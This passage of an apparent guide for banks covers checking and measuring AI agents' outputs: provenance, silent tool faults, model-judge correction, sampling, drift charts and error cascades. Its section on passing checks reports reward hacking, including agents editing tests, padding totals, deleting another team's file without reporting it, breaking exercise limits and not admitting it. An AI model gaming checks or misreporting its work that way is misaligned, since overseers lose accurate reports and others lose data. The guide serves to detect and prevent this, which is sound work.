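The agent's explanations need as much care as its numbers. Suppose the euro loans also stood at €68.24 million in September, when the rate was $1.12. The change in the exchange rate alone then accounts for $3.7 million of the rise in dollars. If the agent had written that overdue loans rose by $14 million "because more customers fell behind", the figure would match the data but the explanation would be at least partly wrong.

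### Wrong numbers with correct-looking citations

The printed report might cite "Risk database, retail loans over 90 days overdue, 31 October 2026". The same citation could appear under any of these figures:

| What happened | Figure | What would reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing went wrong | $412 million | – |
| The agent left credit cards out of the query | $372 million | Comparison with the finance department's total |
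| The database used a copy from 1 November, before month-end corrections | $405 million | The load time in the provenance record |
| The query tool ignored the category filter, so the total included business loans | $655 million | A consistency check on the tool |

A citation shows where the agent looked, but it does not prove that the agent asked the right question, that the data were current or that the answer supports the sentence. The citation in the second row leads to a real table of retail loans in a real database, which may make the wrong figure more convincing.

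The software can check every figure in every report. It first reruns the stored query on the same copy of the data. If the result differs, the number in the report did not come from that query, or someone has changed the data since. The software then applies the recorded conversion and rounding and compares the result with the printed number.

However, rerunning a query also repeats its mistakes. The query that left out credit cards would return $372 million every time. To catch the error before the report goes out, the bank has to compare the figure with a total from a different system, as BCBS 239 recommends.

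Claims that rest on a passage of text need another test. Suppose the policy-check agent marks a $180 client dinner as compliant and cites section 4.2 of the expenses policy, which allows up to $200 "with a manager's prior approval". Software can confirm that section 4.2 exists and contains those words. But the expense record shows no approval, so the section does not support the agent's claim. To catch this, a reviewer has to compare the claim with the passage and the expense record. A model judge can do a first check if it receives only those three items, without the agent's own argument, and staff can review a sample of its verdicts.

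Language models have often cited sources that do not support their statements. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its individual statements lacked support. These models are now old and the questions were not about finance, so the rates are weak evidence about a current agent that works from a bank's own records. A bank could get a more useful figure by checking a few hundred cited statements from its own reports in the same way.

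### Tools that return wrong data without an error

Sometimes an agent makes the right request and the tool returns a wrong result that looks normal. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark that tests how agents handle faulty tools. It has 270 simulated tools, modelled on real ones in areas such as finance, travel and office work, and 400 tasks at four levels of complexity. Each task runs once with working tools and once with each of four kinds of fault, for 2,000 test cases in total.

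In two kinds of fault, the tool reports an error. In the other two, it returns well-formed data that are wrong, such as a negative stock count. Each type can be temporary, so that trying again works, or permanent, so that the agent has to find another route or stop. An agent recovers if it does one of these things successfully. The average recovery rates for nine models, whose prompts warned them that tools might fail, were roughly:

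| Fault | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| The tool reports an error | 81% | 38% |
| The tool returns wrong data without an error | 28% | 18% |

Recovery was on average 37 percentage points lower when the fault was silent. Without the warning, some models almost always failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks with working tools, but under 6% with a temporary silent fault and 28% with that fault and the warning. Among the open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about 18 points in ordinary task completion but only 5 points in recovery.

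ToolMaze introduces faults deliberately, so it can't show how often tools fail in normal use, and newer models may do better. But silent faults do occur in real systems. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research databases with plausible mistakes, such as a misnamed filter or a mistyped date. Eleven gave no error for at least one mistake. In the worst case, the database ignored the filter and returned a count 691 times too large.

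The study also tested a remedy that a bank could copy. The software sends two extra queries and checks that the answers fit together. For the overdue loans, the retail total and the total for all other categories should add up to the total for all loans:

- If the tool works: $412 million + $243 million = $655 million.
- If the tool ignores the category filter: $655 million + $655 million = $1,310 million, which does not match $655 million.

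How often agents gave a wrong count depended heavily on what the software did when the check failed. In tests on seven open-weight models, agents with no protection gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with a fault. When the software attached a warning to the suspect number, agents still gave a wrong count in 70.1% of runs. Telling them they could answer "cannot be determined" cut the rate to 18.2%, although individual models ranged from zero to 59%. When the software withheld the number, the rate fell to 1.7%. Three versions of GPT-5.6 showed a similar drop, from 70.2% to 0.5%.

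Withholding numbers leaves some questions unanswered. When a quarter of tasks had a fault, agents answered only 67% of them, but 3.3% of those answers were wrong. This is a good trade-off for a management report, because an analyst can fill in a missing number but may never question a wrong one that looks plausible.

The check would not catch the missing credit cards, because the tool would apply the agent's incomplete filter correctly. It would also miss a stale copy, since all three queries would use the same old data. A bank therefore still needs the load time and the comparison with finance. It can also make its own tools reject any filter name they do not recognise. In tests on nine public databases whose documentation gave one wrong filter name, this step alone cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0%.

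### Documents from outsiders

The onboarding agent has a harder job because the bank does not control the agent's sources. A provenance record can show that an applicant uploaded a particular utility bill on 6 October and that the address came from page 1, but not that the bill is genuine.

To test whether a document is authentic, the bank has to use evidence from outside it. The bank can get the company's details directly from the official register, verify a digital signature, or ask the organisation that issued the document. The provenance record should distinguish a copy the applicant supplied from one the bank obtained itself, even when the two look identical. Text inside the file, such as a stamp that reads "certified copy", is part of the applicant's claim and should not change how the record labels the file's source.

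Extraction errors happen when the document is right but the agent misreads it. The record should include the original text and its position on the page as well as the value the agent entered, so that a checker can compare them quickly. Some documents have built-in checks, such as the check digit for the date of birth in a passport's machine-readable lines. For 12 August 1974, written 740812, software multiplies the six digits by 7, 3, 1, 7, 3 and 1 and adds the results to get 122. The last digit, 2, is the check digit. If the agent swaps the first two digits of the date, the sum is 110, which ends in 0 instead of 2, so the software can detect the mistake. A forger can also calculate the correct digit, so a match doesn't show that the passport is real.

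Sources can also conflict. An agent that chooses the address that appears most often can be wrong, because the applicant may have given the same wrong address to three companies. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a benchmark for agents with unreliable tools, rejects this method for this or a similar reason. Its correct answers come from checking that every source has responded, putting the results in the same format and resolving the contradictions.

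For the onboarding agent, the first two steps may remove the conflict, for example when one document abbreviates "Road" and another doesn't. If a real difference remains, the register can list which source takes priority for each field. The company register might take priority for the registered office, while a recent lease is better evidence of the trading address. Where no rule applies, the agent should stage both values with their sources and leave the choice to an officer.

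### Labelling text that an agent wrote

An agent that reads its own earlier reports may cite its guesses as evidence. Suppose the report agent, in its October commentary, attributed the rise in overdue loans to higher fuel prices, which was a guess. In November it reads that commentary and writes that fuel prices "continued" to push up overdue loans, citing the October report. By January, a reader can find three official reports with the same explanation and no data to support it.

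To prevent this, the software can attach a label to everything an agent writes. The label should include:

- the agent and its version, the task and the date
- the provenance records behind each statement, or a note that there are none
- the name of anyone who reviewed the text, and what they checked
- whether someone has since corrected or withdrawn it.

When an agent later reads labelled text, the software should make it cite the original records rather than the text itself. Two documents that rely on the same query then count as one source, and a statement with no records behind it, such as the one about fuel prices, does not count as a source. Human approval should not change this, because approving a paragraph adds no evidence for it.

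The label has to stay with the data when software copies or summarises it. Shah and Kathrotia describe "authority collapse", in which software condensing an agent's stored memories keeps a claim but drops the limits on how far to trust it. They cite tests in which this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing a label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

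Labels can also be too broad. If a summary takes the lowest trust level of any of its sources, one sentence from an applicant's letter makes the whole summary untrusted, and staff will soon ignore the label. Shah and Kathrotia suggest tracking the source of each claim, or summarising trusted and untrusted material in separate passages.

Staff will also paste agents' text into emails and slides, where the label is lost. A bank could print a short reference to the provenance record beside each figure. It could also keep emails and slides out of the source register, so that agents could still read them for background but could not cite them as the source of a number.

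## Measuring the quality of agent outputs

To learn how often an agent is wrong, a bank has to define what counts as an error for that agent, check enough outputs to estimate an error rate, and repeat the checks when something changes. Tracing every figure the agent writes to an approved source is not enough to establish that rate.

### A separate definition of quality for each agent

| Agent | What to measure | Where the right answer comes from | Most serious error |
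|---|---|---|---|
| Report agent | Share of figures that reconcile; share of claims that the evidence supports; material omissions | Finance department's totals, provenance records, experts | A wrong total that leads a committee to change a limit |
| Policy-check agent | Share of breaches missed; share of flags that are false alarms | Compliance staff's decisions on a sample of passes and flags | A pass for a large payment that breaks the policy |
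| Coding agent | Share of changes that pass tests, security scans and review; faults after release | Tests, scanners, engineers, incident records | A security hole in released code |
| Onboarding agent | Accuracy of each field, weighted by consequence | Original documents, official registers | A wrong name that makes sanctions screening miss a match |

Overall accuracy is almost useless for judging the policy-check agent because breaches are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 transactions break the policy. An agent that passes everything is 99.5% accurate but catches none of the breaches. A second agent that catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 200 sound transactions is less accurate, at just under 98%, but far more useful. The share of breaches it misses (10%) and the share of its flags that are false alarms (82%) describe its performance better than overall accuracy does.

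An average also hides serious errors by the onboarding agent, because some fields matter more than others. Here are invented results for two versions of the agent, each of which entered 20,000 fields:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Badly formatted phone numbers | 195 | 60 |
| Wrong names or dates of birth | 5 | 40 |
| Field accuracy | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Errors weighted by consequence | 445 | 2,060 |

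The last row gives a phone number error a weight of 1 and an identity error a weight of 50. Version B makes half as many errors as version A, but by this measure it does more than four times the harm. The weight of 50 is a judgement, and a large enough drop in phone number errors could still offset a few more identity errors. The bank should therefore also set a limit on identity errors that applies regardless of the other scores.

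The report agent's figures and claims need separate scores, because a report can contain a correct total and an unsupported explanation. Tests, scans and review check the coding agent's work only before release, so the bank also has to count the faults that appear afterwards.

### Setting thresholds before seeing the results

The bank should write down the error rates it will accept before it tests the agent. A team that has spent six months on an agent and then measures a 4% error rate will be tempted to accept it. The people who rely on the output can set the limit better than the team can, because they know the consequences of an error. The anti-money-laundering team, for example, might accept errors in 1% of addresses but in only 0.1% of names.

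Developers can also mislead themselves by picking the best of many attempts. Suppose they try 20 versions of a prompt on the same 100 test cases, and every version has a true error rate of 5%. If the results are independent, there is a 53% chance that at least one version makes no more than one error. The team would then report an error rate of 1% or less for a prompt that is no better than the others. To prevent this, the bank can keep a second set of cases that the developers never see, and test only the chosen version on it.

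### Fixed rules and repeated runs

Fixed rules are the easiest check to run, and software can apply them to every output. They can confirm that the parts of a total add up, that a director's date of birth is not in the future, or that new code passes a security scan. Reconciliation takes a little more work because it needs a second source, such as the finance department's total that exposed the missing credit cards. But fixed rules will miss a wrong date of birth that looks valid.

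The next step up in cost is to run the same task several times and compare the answers. A model's output varies from run to run, so an agent may read a smudged date correctly once and wrongly the next time. The bank can do this on past tasks, with the agent's write tools disconnected. If the agent gets a case right in c of n runs, the estimated chance that k runs will all be right is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

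Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The agent was right in five of six runs on that case, or 83% of the time, but with k = 4, the estimated chance of four correct runs in a row is only 5/15, or 33%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, tests 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in groups of four that differ only in details such as names or layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, which required a model to answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

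Repeated runs cannot expose an error that the agent makes every time, so an agent that always misreads the same kind of form will look stable. In Google's test, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs.

The test's error rates do not transfer directly to a bank, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed and gave the models no tools. The pattern of errors is more useful, particularly for the onboarding agent. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of wrong answers, and reading text in pictures was among the hardest tasks for models but among the easiest for people.

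Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score under the stricter measure from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. A bank should therefore score scanned documents separately from typed text, and should not expect a higher reasoning setting to fix misread passports.

### Correcting a model judge's errors

A model judge can grade far more outputs than experts have time for, but it makes mistakes. The bank can measure how often by having experts grade a few hundred of the same outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Comparing the two sets of grades gives the judge's sensitivity (Se), the share of wrong outputs it flags, and its specificity (Sp), the share of correct outputs it does not flag.

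If the true error rate is e, the judge flags a share q of all outputs:

q = e × Se + (1 − e) × (1 − Sp)

The first part is the wrong outputs that the judge catches, and the second is the correct outputs that it flags by mistake. Solving for e gives the corrected error rate:

e = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, and flags 6% of outputs. The corrected error rate is 0.03 / 0.77, or about 3.9%. In 1,000 outputs, about 39 are wrong. The judge flags about 31 of those and 29 of the 961 correct ones, so nearly half of its flags are false alarms, and it misses about eight errors.

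The result depends heavily on specificity. If it were 95% instead of 97%, the same 6% flag rate would imply an error rate of only 1.3%. Suppose the bank measured specificity on 200 correct outputs, of which the judge wrongly flagged six. The true specificity could plausibly be from about 94% to 99%, so the corrected error rate could be from zero to about 6%. With 2,000 correct outputs and 60 false flags, the range would narrow to roughly 3% to 5%, ignoring uncertainty in the other two figures. A small calibration exercise may therefore be enough to identify a bad judge, but too imprecise to correct the error rate measured by a good one.

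The formula also assumes that the judge is as accurate on this month's outputs as it was on the ones the experts graded. If the formula gives a negative error rate, the judge's accuracy has probably changed.

### How far to trust a model judge

Kelly and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon as judges and had them separately label the cause of 1,492 failures. The two chose the same cause 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.81. They differed more on the vaguer question of whether an answer hedged. One found hedging in 19% of cases and the other in 13%. A bank will probably get more consistent verdicts by asking a judge whether an address matches a document than by asking whether a commentary is clear.

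Two models may agree because they make the same mistake, so their agreement does not show that experts would agree with them. The researchers checked some of the labels by hand but did not have people validate them.

A second model audited the one that graded the answers. It flagged only 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly correct. But it reviewed only answers marked wrong, so it could not find wrong answers that the grader had accepted. These mistakes are more dangerous for a bank, and experts have to look for them among the outputs that the grader passed.

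A model used as a judge may also favour its own work. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its staff's work. The models preferred their own output to better human work, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). A bank that uses one model as both agent and judge could therefore get scores that are too high. It can choose a judge from another developer and hide who or what produced each output, but neither step replaces the comparison with experts.

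### Expert review and sample size

Expert review is the most expensive check and usually the best reference for the others, but experts also disagree. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which 28 graders in computing education used the same rubric. Their agreement was close to zero, and individual graders were inconsistent when they marked the same work again. The problem is likely to be worse for the report agent's commentary than for the onboarding agent's fields, because checking a date of birth against a passport leaves less room for opinion than judging commentary. Two experts can grade part of the sample separately, and the bank can then clarify the rubric wherever they differ.

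If experts check 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct outputs would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The bank can therefore set a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the error rate. When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the sample size approximates this bound.

By the same rule, showing that no more than 0.1% of names are wrong takes a sample of about 3,000 names with no errors. A single error in a sample of 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. Because reviewers miss some errors, the upper bound should be higher than the formula gives. If they catch only 80% of errors, finding none in 300 names gives an upper bound of about 1.2%.

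A simple random sample works poorly for errors that are rare and costly. Stratified sampling divides the outputs into groups and takes a separate sample from each. Suppose the policy-check agent passes 20,000 transactions in a month, and experts review 400 of them:

| Transaction value | Passes | Reviewed | Wrong | Estimated wrong passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 18,000 | 150 | 3 | 360 |
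| $1,000 to $100,000 | 1,800 | 150 | 3 | 36 |
| Over $100,000 | 200 | 100 | 4 | 8 |

A simple random sample of 400 would include only about four of the largest transactions. It would have a 15% chance of including at least one of the eight wrong passes in that group, whereas the stratified sample included four of them.

To estimate the overall error rate, the bank has to add up the last column instead of pooling the samples. The total is 404 wrong passes out of 20,000, or 2.0%. Dividing the ten errors by the 400 reviews would give 2.5%, which is too high because the sample has a disproportionate share of large transactions. The bank might also check all 200 of the largest transactions, since that takes only 100 more reviews.

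### Detecting a gradual decline

An agent that met its thresholds in June may perform worse by November, for example because applicants have started sending photographs instead of scans. A control chart helps to distinguish such a decline from chance by plotting the errors in each period against a limit that normal variation should rarely exceed.

Suppose experts check 200 of the onboarding agent's fields each week and the normal error rate is 2%, which is four errors a week. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 2. The chart raises an alarm at ten errors if the limit is set three standard deviations above the average.

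The chart works well for a sudden failure but is slow to detect a small one. If the error rate rises to 3%, the experts will find an average of six errors a week. The chance of finding the ten or more needed to raise an alarm is about 8% in any given week, so an alarm would take about three months on average.

A CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is better at detecting small, lasting changes because it adds up the excess from week to week:

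S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the number of errors in week t, and k is a reference value halfway between the normal and the unacceptable level. In this case k is 5. The sum never falls below zero, so a good spell in spring cannot hide a bad one in autumn. Suppose the bank sets the alarm for any sum above 8:

| Week | Errors | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 |
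| 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 7 | 9 |

The alarm goes off in week 7, although no single week reached the control chart's limit of ten. A lower alarm level would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms. The bank can run both methods on the same data, using the control chart to detect sudden failures.

Neither method identifies the cause. The agent may be worse, the documents may be harder to read, or a new grader may be stricter. Comparing document types and the versions recorded in the traces should narrow down the cause. If a model judge supplies the error counts, an update to the judge could also change them.

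### Test results on finance and office work

Published benchmarks can help a bank choose which models to try, but they are weak evidence about a particular agent. Epoch AI's testing is the closest to a bank's own, because Epoch grades models by the standard it applies to its employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average in October. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task.

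In this evaluation, 65% of the outputs counted as failures because a manager would have rejected or revised them if a person had submitted them. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set the models' word budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then reported this as a key finding about the models. A bank's report agent could make a similar mistake if it described a drop in records caused by a failed data load as a fall in customer activity.

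In November's round, none of the six models met Epoch's employee standard. Hong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. A bank choosing between them by that index would have missed a large difference in practical work.

Epoch's tasks include planning research and designing graphics, which are more open-ended than most work a bank would give an agent. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, and Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. The results are therefore more relevant to the report agent's commentary than to its tables.

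The research firm SemiAnalysis released the GDPx benchmark in November 2026. It covers 11 fields, including finance. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe 206 tasks they made with 14 specialist data suppliers. If the tasks were spread evenly, finance would have about 19, which is too few to separate two good models reliably because a single task would move a model's finance score by more than five points.

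The model that ranks first overall can also be the wrong one for a particular agent. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx overall, but Kan and colleagues consider it bad at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, showed a similar pattern on Epoch's index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. For the coding agent, the bank should use the software engineering scores.

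Another test, ORGWorld, is closer to conditions inside a company. Agents work through simulated nine-hour days in which their responsibilities change and they must follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. The four example agents have shorter and narrower tasks, so they should fail less often. But the results are a good reason not to expand an agent's role to a whole job just because it does well on single tasks.

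Some agents have to work through a system's screens because there is no other way to connect to it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this kind of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7%. OpenAI lists updating customer records among GPT-6 Astra's uses, but a failure rate above a quarter would be far too high for an unattended agent in a live customer database. The onboarding agent's staging tool avoids much of this difficulty.

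A bank needs its own test set to predict how well an agent will do the bank's work. It can take a few hundred finished tasks, have experts confirm the right answers, and run the agent on the original inputs. The agent must not be able to find the answers during the test. For example, the report agent normally reads last month's report, so a test on September's figures should withhold every report from September onwards.

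### Passing a check without doing the task

An agent can pass a check in ways that defeat the check's purpose. The coding agent might edit a failing test, or write code that returns the expected answer only for the test's inputs. If its totals have to add up, the report agent could insert a line called "other adjustments" for the difference. If an applicant has moved, the onboarding agent could copy the old address from the company register to pass a comparison with the register. The policy-check agent could avoid missing any breaches by flagging every transaction.

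Developers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. The security startup Gray Swan measures it in 25 scenarios and keeps the test items private to keep them out of models' training data. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

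The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this, but a check on free space alone would have recorded a success.

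These rates are unlikely to match those in a bank, because Gray Swan's scenarios test for cheating and a bank's permissions would block some of the shortcuts, such as deleting another team's file. The differences between models are more informative than the rates. A bank choosing between two models of similar ability has a good reason to avoid one that cheats in more than half of its runs.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested for cheating did cheat, in exercises where models had to hack a simulated system within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that GPT-5.4 broke the limits in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. Hacking exercises probably encourage rule-breaking more than data entry does. But most of the models would not admit to the cheating afterwards, which is another reason not to rely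 on an agent's own account of its work. CyberScoop adds that the institute found no link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, so a bank should not assume that a more capable replacement will cheat less.

The bank can make cheating harder by giving the coding agent one set of tests and keeping a second set where the agent cannot read it. If the agent's changes pass 98% of the visible tests but only 81% of the hidden ones, it has probably fitted its code to the tests it could see. Engineers should not pass the details of hidden failures back to the agent, because it could then fit its code to those tests too.

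Independent checks help when the agent can predict what the bank will test. An onboarding officer who compares the address with the applicant's form as well as the company register will notice if the agent copied the wrong address. The agent also must not have write access to the tests, the scoring software or the reference data. Finally, the bank can pair measures that trade off against each other, such as missed breaches and false alarms. An agent that flags every transaction will miss no breaches but will have a high false-alarm rate.

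### Which changes require new tests

Test results apply to the version of the agent that the bank tested. A change to any of its parts can make them out of date:

| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Model, or its reasoning setting | All test cases with repeated runs, including the checks for cheating |
| Prompt | All test cases, because a fix for one case may break another |
| Tool, or the description of it that the model reads | Tasks that use the tool, including runs where it fails or returns wrong data |
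| Data source | Figures from the old and new sources for the same dates, then the tasks that use them |
| Mandate (the job the bank has given the agent) | The definition of quality, the thresholds and the permissions, then a new set of cases |
| Model judge | Sensitivity and specificity against experts |

Changing a model's reasoning setting can affect the quality of its outputs, even though the model's name stays the same. In Google's test, lowering the effort setting cut Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the strict measure from 80.5% to 63.1%, but made no clear difference to Gemini 4 Neon. Because the effect varies between models, the bank has to test it on its own.

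A change of mandate is also easy to miss because it doesn't require a change to the software. If managers start to use the policy-check agent's expense flags to judge individual employees, a false alarm becomes much more serious than when it only took five minutes of a compliance officer's time. The rate of false alarms that the bank previously accepted may then be too high.

A vendor can also change the model a bank uses without the bank doing anything. Kelly and colleagues left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their main results because Google had retired it and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A bank whose software still requested the old model would have received answers from a model it had never tested.

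The bank can ask the vendor for a model version that will not change and for notice before the vendor retires it. It can also record the version returned with each response and stop the agent if that version is not on its approved list. To detect changes that the version label does not show, the bank can run the same 50 tasks every night. If the agent normally gets at least 48 right and one night gets 41, something has probably changed, and the bank can hold the agent's writes while staff investigate.

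### Running old and new versions side by side

Before the bank replaces a version of an agent, it can run the new version alongside the old one on live work. Both versions receive the same inputs and read the same copy of the data, but only the old version's output takes effect. The software sends the new version's writes to a separate store and returns a simulated confirmation for each, so the new version continues as if the write had succeeded. The new version needs its own agent identity.

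Suppose both versions of the onboarding agent process 1,000 applications and produce the same details for 940. Experts grade the other 60 without knowing which version produced which answer:

| Result | Applications |
|---|---|
| Only the new version is right | 40 |
| Only the old version is right | 15 |
| Both are wrong, in different ways | 5 |

If the two versions were equally good, a split as uneven as 40 to 15 would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the time. The experts reached this result with 60 reviews instead of 1,000. They should still check a sample of the 940 cases where the versions agreed, since both may have made the same error, especially if the same vendor trained both models.

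The new version is better on average, but the bank also has to read the 15 cases that the new version got wrong and the old version got right. If 12 are formatting errors and three are wrong dates of birth, the new version may exceed the limit on identity errors despite doing better overall. The developers would then have to fix those errors and repeat the comparison on new applications.

Running two versions of an agent in parallel costs about twice as much as running one, and the comparison is less reliable for long tasks. Once the coding agent's two versions have made different changes, they are responding to different test results, so engineers can compare only the finished work.

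If the new version passes, the bank can give it 5% of applications at first and raise the share as long as the results stay good. It should keep the old version ready in case it has to switch back. It can do so only until the vendor retires the old model, so it has to start the comparison well before that date.

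## Controlling errors in outputs that feed later decisions

An agent that meets its quality thresholds still produces some wrong outputs, and other systems may use a wrong value for months before anyone looks at it again. The bank therefore has to limit how far an error can spread and be able to correct the decisions that relied on it.

### One wrong field and the decisions that use it

Suppose a company in Leeds applies for an account in March. Its majority owner lives in a country the bank treats as high-risk for money laundering. The ownership form lists addresses for both the company and the owner, and the onboarding agent reads the wrong one. It proposes "United Kingdom" as the owner's country, and an officer approves it.

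| Step | Effect of the wrong country | Who could notice | Why they may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The value enters the live record | The onboarding officer | "United Kingdom" looks right for a company in Leeds |
| Risk rating | Software rates the company low-risk instead of high-risk | Anti-money-laundering analysts | They review only high ratings by hand |
| Monitoring rules | Payments raise an alert above $100,000 instead of $10,000 | Investigators | They see only payments that raise alerts |
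| Policy-check agent | It passes a $60,000 payment under the rules for low-risk customers | Compliance staff who sample passes | They compare the payment with the same wrong record |
| Management report | The count of owners in high-risk countries is one too low | The risk committee | It sees only totals |

After the approval, every step works as designed. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse data, calls a result a "cascade error" if it is wrong only because a reasonable step used a wrong input. Testing the policy-check agent on its own would not reveal the problem.

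HSBC had a similar gap long before banks used AI agents. In 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the bank £63.9 million for weaknesses in its automated transaction monitoring between 2010 and 2018. According to the FCA's *Decision Notice* (2021), one monitoring system did not capture codes for country of residence and nationality, which affected 24 million transactions in six months. HSBC did not reconcile the system's data with the source systems, a check that could have exposed the gap. The fine also covered many other failings listed in the notice.

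Errors also become harder to spot as later steps build on them. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 wrong figures in a chain of four agents that turned company filings into financial reports. GPT-4o, used as an auditor without access to the source documents, flagged 72.0% of them just after the first agent extracted the figures, but only 50.9% in the finished reports. By then, a wrong cost might have become a percentage change and then part of a sentence about supply problems.

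### How errors add up

Suppose the onboarding agent enters 10,000 records, and experts who grade a sample find errors in 2% of them, which implies about 200 wrong records overall. If reviewers catch 60% of errors planted to test them, and catch real errors at the same rate, they will correct about 120 of the 200 and miss about 80.

If the customers in those 80 records each make 40 payments a month, the bank could apply the wrong monitoring rules to 3,200 payments each month.

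Later steps add errors of their own. If three dependent steps each introduce an error in 2% of cases and catch nothing, the share of results with at least one error is:

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

This calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If all three steps fail on the same poor scans, their errors overlap and the share could be as low as 2%.

Overlap between a maker and a checker has the opposite effect, because the checker then misses the very errors that the maker makes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models are both wrong. Here p₁ and p₂ are their error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors:

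both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each decide whether an owner lives in a high-risk country, and each is wrong on 2% of 10,000 records:

| Correlation between errors | Records where both are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 53 |
| 1 | 200 |

A bank that assumed the two models fail independently would expect four errors to get past both. At a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' own answers, 53 would get past.

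### How often models make the same mistakes

A checker that runs on the same model as the maker is especially risky. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without telling them which model had produced each answer. Each model was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high.

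If a checker misses 40% of another model's errors, those ratios imply that it would miss about 61% to 85% of its own. Roughly 120 to 170 of the bank's 200 wrong records would then remain, instead of 80. Models asked to start again without seeing their first answer still repeated the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases. These were small models on a difficult visual task, so the rates may not apply to a bank's forms, but the onboarding agent also has to read images.

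Choosing a different model helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.

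Gorbett and colleagues found the same limit when they used simple classifiers to read the internal activity of 15 models. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. One reason is that shared errors also depend on how often each model is wrong, so a checker's accuracy matters as well as its model family.

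Adding more models has diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

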